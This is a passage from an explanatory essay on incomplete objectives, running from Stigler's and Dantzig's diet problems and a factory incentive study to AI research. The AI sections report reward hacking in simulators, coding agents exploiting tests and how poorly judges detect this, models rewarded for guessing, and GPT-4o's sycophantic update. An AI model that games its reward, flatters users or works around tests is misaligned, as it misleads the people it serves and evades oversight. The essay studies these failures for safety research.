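A man on this diet eats about a pound of flour and more than three-quarters of a pound of beans every day. The option set contains every combination of foods that supplies the nine nutrients, and the stated payoff is minus the cost, which leaves out taste and variety. Stigler wanted to know what nutrition alone costs, and he did not recommend that anyone eat this way. The function was complete for his purpose, but it would omit a great deal if someone used it to plan real meals.

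Stigler's diet is an example of *linear programming*, in which one chooses quantities to maximise or minimise a weighted sum, subject to limits that are also weighted sums. Wallingford and Masters (2025) note that Stigler saw it as one instance of a much larger class of problems. He had no exact method for solving it. George Dantzig later found one, the simplex method, and in 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators tested it on Stigler's data, which took about 120 person-days. Dantzig (1990) recounts in *The Diet Problem* that the true minimum was $39.69, only 24 cents lower than Stigler's estimate.

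Such diets are monotonous because of the mathematics as well as the prices. Suppose a diet contains ten foods and has to meet nine requirements. Because there are more foods than requirements, one can shift the amounts in some proportion that leaves all nine totals unchanged. The cost changes at a constant rate along this shift, so it doesn't rise in at least one direction, and one can continue that way until some food reaches zero. A cheapest diet therefore never needs more than nine foods, whatever they cost. The agricultural economist Jerry Foytik reported that a diet with only nutritional requirements included six or seven foods, and thought that many American families would find it quite unacceptable.

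*The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) estimates the cost of restoring the missing component, taste. Locks computed two monthly diets for an adult man from 392 foods sold in supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma, in January 1976. The first had to keep eleven nutrients within limits and could include no food more than ninety times, or once a meal. It cost 52 cents a day and included both brown and white sugar at every meal, and chocolate snaps and vanilla wafers at nearly every one. The second also had to follow rules about taste, which set a minimum number of meals between servings of the same food and required at least sixty servings of meat or fish a month, with tartar sauce for all fish. It contained 68 foods instead of 20 and cost $1.15 a day.

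The difference of 63 cents measures what it costs to restore palatability, not how much the man values it. If he values the better meals at a dollar a day, the cheap diet saves him 63 cents but loses him a dollar's worth of enjoyment, so his regret is 37 cents. If he values them at only 50 cents, the cheap diet is the right choice and the omission does no harm. The rules also protected taste only up to the level they set, so the second diet contained exactly sixty servings of meat or chicken because nothing rewarded adding more.

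Dantzig discovered a more dangerous omission when he tried the method on himself. In the early 1950s, while he was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. The diet had to supply the necessary nutrients in under 1,500 calories. He wasn't trying to save money, so he replaced cost with a new objective, the feeling of being full. After much thought, he measured this by the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He had data on over 500 foods punched into cards for RAND's IBM 701 and told his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever it prescribed. His colleague Ray Fulkerson objected that people solve such models to produce schedules for others, not for themselves.

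The first menu was odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid and mistakenly gave its water content as zero, so each gallon counted as more than eight pounds of solid food. With the correct water content, each gallon would have counted for much less.

The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Salt has weight but no water or calories, so by Dantzig's measure a salty cube is filling and uses little of the calorie allowance. His objective had no term for the harm that so much salt would do, and the nutritional requirements set no limit on it. He discovered the problem at breakfast, when he tried to drink four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he rang his doctor to ask why there was no limit, the doctor replied that none was needed because most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt.

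A table of nutrient requirements written for people can reasonably leave out the danger of acute salt poisoning, because that danger is close to zero at the amounts anyone would willingly eat. People who use the table already know what it leaves out. The computer was given the table without that knowledge, and its options included amounts of salt that no reader of the table would have considered.

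Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, which he says was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began. The next menu included two pounds of bran. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital after eating that much, so he capped bran too, and the computer returned almost the same menu with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead. Each cap removed one bad option but didn't change the payoff function, so the optimiser chose the next food that scored well. Similarly, if the booking program's developers removed one of a hundred noisy hotels from its list, it could still choose another.

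Anne then ended the experiment. She had been reading the menus, liked some of the ideas in them, and put Dantzig on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds. Her search was far less thorough than the computer's, but she already knew what people can eat. The size of the errors also helped. Dantzig noticed 200 bouillon cubes before he ate them, but he might have accepted a menu with six.

### It never varied where the designer worked

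Bouillon cubes were on Dantzig's list from the start, so he could have thought about salt beforehand. A designer is less likely to notice a missing component when nothing in front of her depends on it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. Once deployed, the robot reaches lava, which she never considered, and drives into it.

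The paper simulates this story in a grid world called Lavaland. Alice designs the reward on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot later runs on a map that is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, which keeps the ratio of dirt to grass the same. In the simplest version, the robot can recognise lava, and its reward for a path is a weighted sum of the features along it. Alice's map has no lava, so the lava term is zero for every path, whatever its weight. On that map, a robot with a weight of −100 on lava would behave exactly like one with a weight of 0 or +5.

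Suppose that on the second map the direct path is 6 squares long, 2 of them lava, and the way round is 10 squares. Each square subtracts 1 from the stated payoff, and Alice's true payoff also subtracts 100 for each lava square. The stated payoff is −6 for the direct path and −10 for the way round, while the true payoffs are −206 and −10. The robot takes the direct path, which is 4 units better on distance but 200 units worse on safety. Any lava penalty above 2 per square would have sent it the long way, so Alice only needed to know that there might be lava, not how bad it was.

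In a harder version, the robot has no lava detector. It gets fifty sensor readings from each square, and Alice sets the reward by fitting a linear formula to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. Lava then gets whatever value the formula returns for readings unlike any it was fitted to, rather than zero. Suppose one reading is temperature and every example was within a degree of 20. The fitted formula will give temperature a small weight that depends mostly on chance. A weight of 0.001 per degree makes no visible difference on grass, but on lava 1,000 degrees hotter it adds a whole unit, as much as Alice's reward for the target. A weight of −0.001 would subtract a unit and keep the robot away. Leaving a component out of a learned payoff can therefore lead the optimiser either to ignore the danger or to steer towards it.

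Alice can also train a program to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, and attach rewards to the labels. A robot that took its reward literally did worse with this approach. The program has no label for lava, so it must give each lava square one of the other three, and it has a fair chance of labelling at least one a target. If each square independently had a 5% chance of being mislabelled this way, a patch of twenty lava squares would contain at least one false target 64% of the time.

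The researchers put the lava there themselves, whereas Alice, in the story, would learn that her reward had left it out when she lost her robot. They measured how often the robot entered the lava, and a robot that took Alice's reward literally did so more often than one that treated the reward as evidence of what she wanted. Lavaland demonstrates the effect of an omission that the researchers built in, rather than one found in a working system.

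A year earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described a robot whose task is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The paper explains that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest, so an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". The robot has no use for the vase, which is simply in the way. Neither this example nor the lava one depends on the competition for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's later model.

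The vase can illustrate either of the routes described so far. If the designer tested the robot in an empty room, it had nothing to break, and the vase is like the lava. If a vase stood in the corner throughout and she assumed that no one would walk into it, the vase is like the salt. More trials in the empty room would never reveal the omission, but trials in the room with the vase would probably reveal it quickly, as Dantzig's menus did.

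A designer who is worried about the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that there may be many other things the robot could damage, such as a wall or an electrical socket, and that listing them all may not be feasible. They suggest a connection with the *frame problem*, an old problem in artificial intelligence about how to state, without an endless list, everything that an action leaves unchanged. Dantzig had a small version of this problem when he capped one food after another.

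They also give a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average. People have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. This gives an optimiser with an incomplete payoff a reason for caution. Neth's appeal to Chesterton's fence relies on a similar idea. The argument is weaker in places that nobody has arranged, such as a rubbish heap, where a robot's disturbance could do harm or good.

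### It was hard to measure

Some valuable things are left out of an objective because they are hard to measure, even though everyone involved knows about them. A factory owner knows that quality matters, but counting finished units is easier than judging them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this situation in their 1991 multitask model, and *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) uses a simple form of it. A worker divides her effort between quantity and quality, but her employer observes only quantity. On a fixed wage, she puts some effort into both because she cares about the firm or would otherwise be bored. If the employer pays a bonus for each unit produced, she works harder on quantity and less hard on quality, because the model treats the two tasks as substitutes.

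Suppose, for example, that on a fixed wage she puts 10 units of effort into each. Let x and y be the changes in her effort on quantity and quality, and suppose these changes cost her ½x² + ½y² + ½xy. With a bonus of b per unit of quantity, she maximises bx minus this cost. For any x, her best y is −x/2, so she chooses x = 4b/3 and y = −2b/3. The table shows the result and the value to the firm before wages.

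| Bonus (b) | Effort on quantity | Effort on quality | Value if quality counts the same as quantity | Value if quality counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 22 | 38 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 36 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The worker gives up one unit of quality for every two units of quantity she adds, so the bonus helps the firm if a unit of quality is worth less than two units of quantity and harms it if quality is worth more. If a unit of quality is worth three of quantity, the firm does best to pay no bonus, even though 10 units on each task is less effort than it would like. Holmström and Milgrom's general lesson is that incentives should be balanced across tasks. The example depends on the sign of the last cost term. If that term were −½xy, the tasks would be complements, and a bonus of 3 would raise effort on quality from 10 to 12.

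Like Wang and Huang's agent, the worker has her own reasons to do good work, so she gradually gives up quality as the bonus grows.

Hong and colleagues tested the prediction in five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. The firms inspected quality only lightly, from samples, and their inspections did not identify who had made a faulty unit. During some periods, workers could earn an output bonus worth about 40% of their base salary. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every unit and recorded who had made it. The data include more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers.

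Under the bonus, productivity was 16.2% higher than in the control periods and the defect rate was 72.4% higher, which implies that the number of defective units roughly doubled (1.162 × 1.724 ≈ 2.0). Whether a firm gains from this depends on its original defect rate. If 1 unit in 100 was defective, the firm would get about 15 more good units and 1 more bad one for every 100 it used to make. If 10 in 100 were defective, it would get about 6 more good units and 10 more bad ones. In either case, the firm must subtract the cost of the bonus and whatever it loses on each faulty clock that reaches a customer.

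These averages combine very different results for workers on different kinds of base pay. Workers whose base salary was a flat hourly wage raised their productivity by 29.0%, but their defect rate rose by 97.0%. Those who already earned a piece rate, a payment for each unit, raised their productivity by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant increase in their defect rate. The journal version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), likewise reports a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat pay.

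Hong and colleagues explain that workers on piece rates were already producing close to their limits, so the bonus could change little. This explanation requires the cost of extra effort to rise faster at high levels of effort, which the basic model doesn't assume. In the numerical example, adding 3 to the bonus adds 4 units of effort to quantity and removes 2 from quality, whatever the bonus was before. If the explanation is right, the small change among these workers doesn't show that piece rates are safe for quality, because the workers may have given up quality for quantity long before the inspectors arrived.

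The workers responded to encouragement as well as pay. An encouraging letter that offered no money raised productivity by 9% over the baseline, and the effect lasted for the whole experiment.

Other tests of the theory give mixed results, and Hong and colleagues describe the evidence for such trade-offs in earlier work as relatively weak. Some of that evidence comes from experiments in Kenya and India that paid teachers for their students' performance. The students improved on the rewarded measures without getting worse on the others. When an American experiment by Fryer and Holden paid students for academic work, low achievers did worse on unrewarded work but high achievers did not. These findings count against the simple prediction that teachers will neglect whatever their pay omits. However, they cover only the unrewarded outcomes that researchers measured, and teaching one subject may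 also help with another, since a child who reads better can learn more history.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the results may also be weak because people in most of these studies knew that someone could see their unrewarded work. An employee who expects to stay with a firm has reason to protect her reputation even when her contract doesn't mention quality. In a study of piece rates for fitting windscreens, workers had to replace faulty ones at their own expense, so their payoff included quality. Hossain and List ran an earlier experiment in one of the five factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of it. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees at an economics journal to submit their reports on time. The referees worked faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. Their anonymous reports to the authors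 became slightly shorter.

The referee study is the more persuasive comparison because the same people did both kinds of work under the same payment. The two factory experiments involved different tasks, which could also explain why their results differed. If visibility does explain the pattern, omitted components survive in human organisations partly because the people doing the work care about more than their stated payoff. Being watched would not slow down an optimiser that responds only to its stated payoff.

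### It looked too small to matter

The firms in Fujian could have traced each faulty clock to its maker, as the researchers' inspectors did. Whatever their reasons for not doing so, light inspection made some sense while many workers earned the same wage at any speed and had little to gain by rushing. The bonus left out quality and gave them a reason to rush, which made quality more likely to fall and closer inspection more likely to be worth the expense.

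A designer can make the same judgement when she writes a payoff function. She keeps the terms that seem to make a difference and drops the rest, because each extra term takes time to define, needs data and makes the function harder to check. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats some omissions as unavoidable, since in practice the true reward is too complex to write down exactly.

Suppose a restaurant uses a program to choose its vegetable supplier. A weekly order is worth $2,000 if everything arrives fresh, and spoiled vegetables are worth nothing. Among the twenty suppliers in the area, prices for the order differ by up to $300, but the share that arrives fresh ranges only from 99.5% to 100%. Freshness can change the value of an order by at most $10, a thirtieth of the spread in price. The designer leaves freshness out of the objective and has the program minimise price.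 For these suppliers her decision is sound, because the one the program picks can be at most $10 a week worse than the best.

A year later the restaurant lets any supplier in the country bid. One of them charges $40 a week less than the cheapest local firm, which always delivers fresh vegetables, but a tenth of its produce spoils on the way. The program switches to it, and the restaurant loses $200 worth of vegetables a week to save $40, a regret of $160. The designer had judged the value of fresh vegetables correctly, but she had multiplied it by the variation she saw among twenty suppliers, and the new bidder was outside that range. The new supplier's low price was also connected to the spoilage, because keeping vegetables fresh costs money.

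*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models a more pessimistic version of this. It assumes that, given the true reward, the stated reward is statistically independent of the environment in which the agent acts. The designer's choice of what to include can then reflect what she values, but she can't tailor it to the options the agent will find. This assumption is too pessimistic for the restaurant's first year, when the designer knew every supplier, but it fits better once anyone can bid.

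Dropping terms one at a time can also go wrong when two of them favour the same choices. Suppose the original score had included both freshness and the distance to the supplier, and that nearby suppliers always delivered the freshest vegetables. Removing either term alone might change none of the program's choices, because the other would still favour the same suppliers. A designer who tested each removal separately would conclude that both terms were negligible, and if she then removed both, nothing in the score would favour fresh vegetables.

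Not every simplification carries this risk. Stigler, who had to solve his problem by hand, discarded 62 of his 77 foods because the remaining 15 were better sources of nutrients, and Locks left out foods such as caviar that were obviously too expensive. Discarding a food could raise the cost of the final diet, but the diet still had to meet every nutritional requirement. If Stigler had saved effort by dropping the vitamin C requirement instead, the cost could only have stayed the same or fallen, and any saving might have come from leaving out the vegetables that prevent scurvy.

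## What has been measured in AI systems trained on incomplete objectives?

The most direct way to measure the harm from an omission is to train the same system twice, once with the component in its reward and once without it, and compare the results on the true payoff. This requires an explicit true payoff, so researchers often work in simulators, where they can define both the true payoff and the incomplete reward. Evidence from products is harder to interpret. A company may learn from users' complaints that a reward lacked something, but if it then changes several things at once, nobody can tell how much the missing component mattered.

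### Nine faulty rewards

By 2022, researchers had reported many cases of reward hacking but had done little systematic work on when it occurs. Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards by hand for four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, a patient with type 1 diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They scored the agents on the true reward, then repeated the training and scoring with increasingly large neural networks.

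The table groups their nine rewards by the kinds of fault described earlier. The last two columns show whether the true reward dropped as agents became more capable, and whether the drop was sudden.

| Environment | Fault in the reward | Kind of fault | Drop? | Sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
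| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Correlated measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near a merge | Omission | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | No term for political cost | Omission | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of points | Correlated measure | No | No |
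| Diabetes | Health risk, with no term for the price of treatment | Omission | Yes | No |

All three omissions did harm, but only one of the four wrong weights did. One might expect this, because a weight of zero sets no limit on how much of a component an agent will give up. But nine hand-picked cases in different environments are too few to establish the pattern. A fault marked "no" in the table can also still do harm in some cases. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that underweights smooth movement raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

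The omission is easiest to name in the pandemic case, where the stated payoff combines infections with the severity of restrictions but leaves out political cost, which the true payoff also counts. The agent sets one of five levels of social distancing in a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day it sees test results and chooses whether to raise, lower or keep the level. Agents with larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both the use of intensive care and the average severity of restrictions low. This is an excellent policy for health and the economy, but Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because people may resent strict rules when they see few signs of illness. Someone who gave no weight to political cost would prefer the agents with larger networks.

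The diabetes case also depends on whose payoff one uses. The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient, and its reward measures only the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues define the true payoff as that of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, counting both insulin and hospital visits. They price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger agents reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might still prefer the extra safety.

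In Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river. The true payoff is the game score, but one of the faulty reward functions rewards the agent for staying alive and not shooting. A plane that survives earns points by passing checkpoints, so better agents usually did well on both. However, some agents found a bug in the simulator that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or making progress. Leaving progress out of the reward did no harm until agents found this bug. Pan and colleagues also cite a hide-and-seek simulation in which the hiding agents, whose reward had no penalty for leaving the play area, learned to run away endlessly.

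### Why the drops were sudden

Pan and colleagues varied the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a network, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell sharply once the network reached a certain size. This sharp change, which they call a *phase transition*, usually came with a visible change in strategy. When the reward was average speed, for example, small networks let cars merge from a ramp onto a highway, while larger ones stopped the car they controlled on the ramp.

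The gain from such a change can be small. Suppose that twenty cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all twenty-one drive at 9 metres per second. If it stays put, the other twenty drive at 10 and it drives at 0, for an average of about 9.5. Blocking the ramp therefore raises average speed, the stated payoff, by about 6%, but strands one passenger for as long as the simulation runs. Similarly, regret jumped when Hotel D only narrowly overtook Hotel A. Only an agent capable enough to find the blocking strategy does this harm, and the higher payoff gives it a reason to use that strategy in full.

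The stated payoff may not rise noticeably when the true payoff falls. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agents finer control over their acceleration, the stated payoff stayed roughly constant while the true one fell. Giving the pandemic agents more test results had a similar but weaker effect. In both cases, someone who watched only the stated payoff would have missed the decline.

Checking the correlation between the two payoffs would not have been a reliable safeguard either. Pan and colleagues measured it across thirty runs of an agent, early in training and again when the stated payoff was highest. The correlation was usually lower in the later agent but still high in most cases. It was negative for only one of the faulty rewards, which replaced commuting time with average speed.

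The researchers then tried to detect problematic agents without using the true reward, by comparing each agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. For the pandemic reward that left out political cost, six problematic agents and seven acceptable ones gave 42 possible pairs. The best detector's score was equivalent to ranking the problematic agent as more suspicious in 37 of those pairs. Another detector's score was equivalent to 19, slightly below the 21 expected by chance. The detector that did best here did worse than the others on the traffic reward that monitored speed only near the merge, so a designer would have to choose a detector without knowing which omission it needed to find.

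### Putting the missing term back

Pan and colleagues showed that agents trained on incomplete rewards can do badly, but agents trained on complete rewards might have done badly too. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in three of the same environments by training some agents on a faulty reward and others on the true one. They also scored a base policy that imitated ordinary behaviour, such as a standard model of human driving or strategies that governments had used during the pandemic. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in units specific to each simulator. Values closer to zero are better.

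| Environment | Fault in the reward | Base policy | Trained on the faulty reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | No term for political cost | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Diabetes | Price of insulin put ahead of health | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

The pandemic row comes close to the ideal experiment. The agent did more than twice as badly as the base policy when the reward left out political cost, but much better than the base policy when the reward included it. The training method could therefore produce a good policy in this simulator, and the incomplete reward prevented it. Runs on the faulty reward varied, with a standard deviation of 6.9, but the gap between results under the two rewards was about 27.

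Laidlaw and colleagues were testing a way to prevent reward hacking, so they adjusted the training settings to make sure it would occur without their method. Their figures therefore show how bad the outcome can be when an optimiser fully exploits these particular faults, not how often omissions cause harm.

The later study also reversed the roles in the diabetes environment. In the earlier study, the reward included the patient's health but not money. Here, the true payoff was the patient's health, and the faulty reward prioritised saving money on insulin. The agent scored over eight times as badly as the base policy. The faulty reward may have left out health or given it too little weight, so the result can't be confidently attributed to an omission.

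In one of their comparisons, an agent gave only slightly less insulin than usual at each step, so its individual decisions looked much like those of the base policy. Over time, however, the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. Although a little insulin at one moment is merely valuable, a sufficient supply over time is vital to the patient. Comparing the two policies one action at a time would therefore underestimate the damage.

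The political cost in the pandemic case is a term in a sum, so by the earlier definition it is valuable but not vital. Leaving it out still caused a large loss, because it could vary widely between the policies available to the agent. In the traffic case, the true payoff keeps falling as long as a car is stuck on the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues report that in many realistic cases, a proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. The earlier guarantee that regret can't exceed c doesn't apply in those cases, because no finite c exists.

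Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model, using a small reward model's scores as the stated reward and a larger, more robust reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The language model's true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 over training. But nobody can name the component that the small reward model lacks. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not train on the larger reward model for comparison, because they found that a language model could hack it too if they optimised hard enough. A cleaner test with language models would need to leave out a component that somebody can write down.

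### When "I don't know" scores zero

Many tests of language models leave out one such component, the difference between a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages models to guess, much as it encourages students in an exam.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right scores p on average by answering, so to maximise its score it should always guess, even when p is one in a thousand. Now suppose that a wrong answer does the user as much harm as c correct answers do good. The test sets c to zero, but the average true payoff of guessing is p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above c/(1 + c). If c is 1, the model should answer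 only when it is more than 50% sure, and if c is 9, only when it is more than 90% sure.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also compared two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that always indicates when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guessing model scores higher when answers are graded only as right or wrong, so a developer who selects models by their scores will choose it.

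Test results from real models show that a missing term can matter even when it is small. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The next table applies different values of c to these results, per hundred questions.

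| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 20.7 | 20.3 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −13.5 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than the other model. For every 100 questions, it gives two more correct answers but makes 49 more mistakes, so it scores lower once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the reward for a right one. If the penalty equals the reward (c = 1), a model that declined every question would outscore both. Even a small penalty per mistake can therefore change which model is preferred, because the models make so many mistakes.

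The comparison doesn't show that the grading rule caused the difference, because the two models differ in other ways and OpenAI did not train the same model under both rules. Kalai and colleagues also trace false answers to the first stage of training, when a language model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that the model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

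Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance in such cases, and Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that have reduced false answers. They argue that the missing term helps explain why false answers persist after this training, but not why they begin.

### Adding a term for confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, to compare the effects of different rewards. One version received the standard reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also had to state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1, and they subtracted (1 − q)² from its reward if the answer was right and q² if it was wrong.

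If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being correct, p. If p is 0.3 and the model states 100% confidence, its reward averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it states 30% confidence, its reward averages 0.09. The standard reward averages 0.3 in both cases because it has no term for confidence.

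Even with the new term, the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right. When its stated confidence q equals p, its chance of being right, the formula gives an average reward of p², which rises with p. The model therefore gains nothing by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and correctly stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues show that some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right earns an average of about −0.19 at best, while a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence earns 0. The model would earn more by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Restoring a missing component with a badly chosen formula can therefore undermine the incentive to answer correctly that the original reward provided.

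They trained the models on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question properly requires two particular paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions, so the models often had no sound basis for an answer. The table gives accuracy and *calibration error*, which is roughly the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The "New tasks" figures are averages over six other sets of questions.

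| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a separate program to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with a confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It more than halved calibration error on the new tasks. In a separate experiment with mathematical problems, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

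The model trained on the standard reward, which did not reward useful confidence reports, seems to have given almost every answer a confidence near 100%. It got 37% of the questions wrong, and its calibration error was 0.37, exactly what a model would get by always reporting 100% confidence. On the new tasks, the share of wrong answers and the calibration error again matched, at 46%. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

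The experiment changed more than the reward, however. The model trained with the confidence term also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, while the researchers asked the other model for its confidence only during testing. Some of the improvement may come from this extra practice. The separate program that estimated confidence also did almost as well on the original questions, although it assessed a model trained on the incomplete reward. Another part of the system can therefore sometimes supply the missing component, although in this case that required a second large model.

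The confidence term also does not make the model decline to answer. The user gets a reliable measure of confidence and decides whether to use the answer. Knowing when not to rely on an answer hardly matters in a pub quiz, but it may be vital for a drug dose, where a mistake can be fatal.

The rules of these tests allow and reward guessing, so a model that guesses is not cheating. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity contains some information about whether its answers are right. A model may therefore have the information it needs to express doubt, but a reward with no term for doubt does not train it to do so. This is an omission in the reward, whether or not the confident answer is called dishonest.

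### Code that only has to pass

Omission and cheating are harder to separate in programming. A developer can reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of automatic tests. The tests are a proxy for whether the program works, and they usually leave out much else that the software's maintainers care about, such as whether the code is readable and whether it duplicates existing code.

An agent can earn this reward with poor work in two different ways. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts names, and the tests try it on five lists. One agent writes a function that sorts any list correctly but that nobody else can understand, which the tests don't check. Another finds the five expected results in the test files and writes a function that returns them, which is useless because it doesn't sort anything. Adding a term for readability to the reward would correct the first agent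 but not the second, because a function that returns copied answers could also be easy to read.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* uses Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of agents carrying out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The paper sorts 7,114 of these records by what the agent had been told, what it did and whether it earned the reward.

| Instruction | Behaviour | Reward | Records |
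|---|---|---|---|
| Told to exploit the task | Exploited it | Paid | 2,386 |
| Told to exploit the task | Solved it properly | Paid | 1,164 |
| Told to exploit the task | Did not solve it | Not paid | 1,212 |
| No such instruction | Solved it properly | Paid | 2,352 |

Agents could earn the rewards in these tasks through exploits as well as proper solutions, so the rewards left out something that mattered. But the agents in the first row exploited the tasks because someone had told them to try. The records don't show how often an agent would exploit a task without being told to, or whether it would learn to do so from training on such rewards.

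It can be hard to tell afterwards what an agent was doing. Terminal-Wrench reports how well AI judges detect exploits. At a threshold where they wrongly flagged 5% of the honest agents, the judges caught 82% of the exploits when they could read both the instruction and the agent's reasoning, 62% when the instruction was removed, and 44% when they could see only the commands and their results. The 62% figure may be too high, because about a third of the records with the instruction removed still contained traces of it.

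In the paper, a small detector trained on the commands and results alone caught only 23% of the exploits at the same rate of false accusations. The exploits it missed consisted mostly of ordinary commands for listing and reading files, which honest agents also use. A maintainer who sees only a bad program that passes its tests may be unable to tell whether the agent ignored something the tests left out or deliberately worked around the tests. Adding a term to the reward may fix the first problem, but the second also calls for tests that are harder to exploit.

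### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update. According to OpenAI's description, which the blogger lennxa reproduces in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

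In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, the reward still included the component that discouraged flattery, but that component now had too little influence.

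Suppose an honest answer scores 10 on the primary signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 8 and 9. With a weight of w on approval, the honest answer totals 10 + 5w and the flattering one 8 + 9w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.5. Two changes that each add 0.3 to w would be harmless separately, but together they would make the flattering answer score higher. OpenAI's early assessment describes a similar case, in which each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company thought each may have contributed to the problem when combined.

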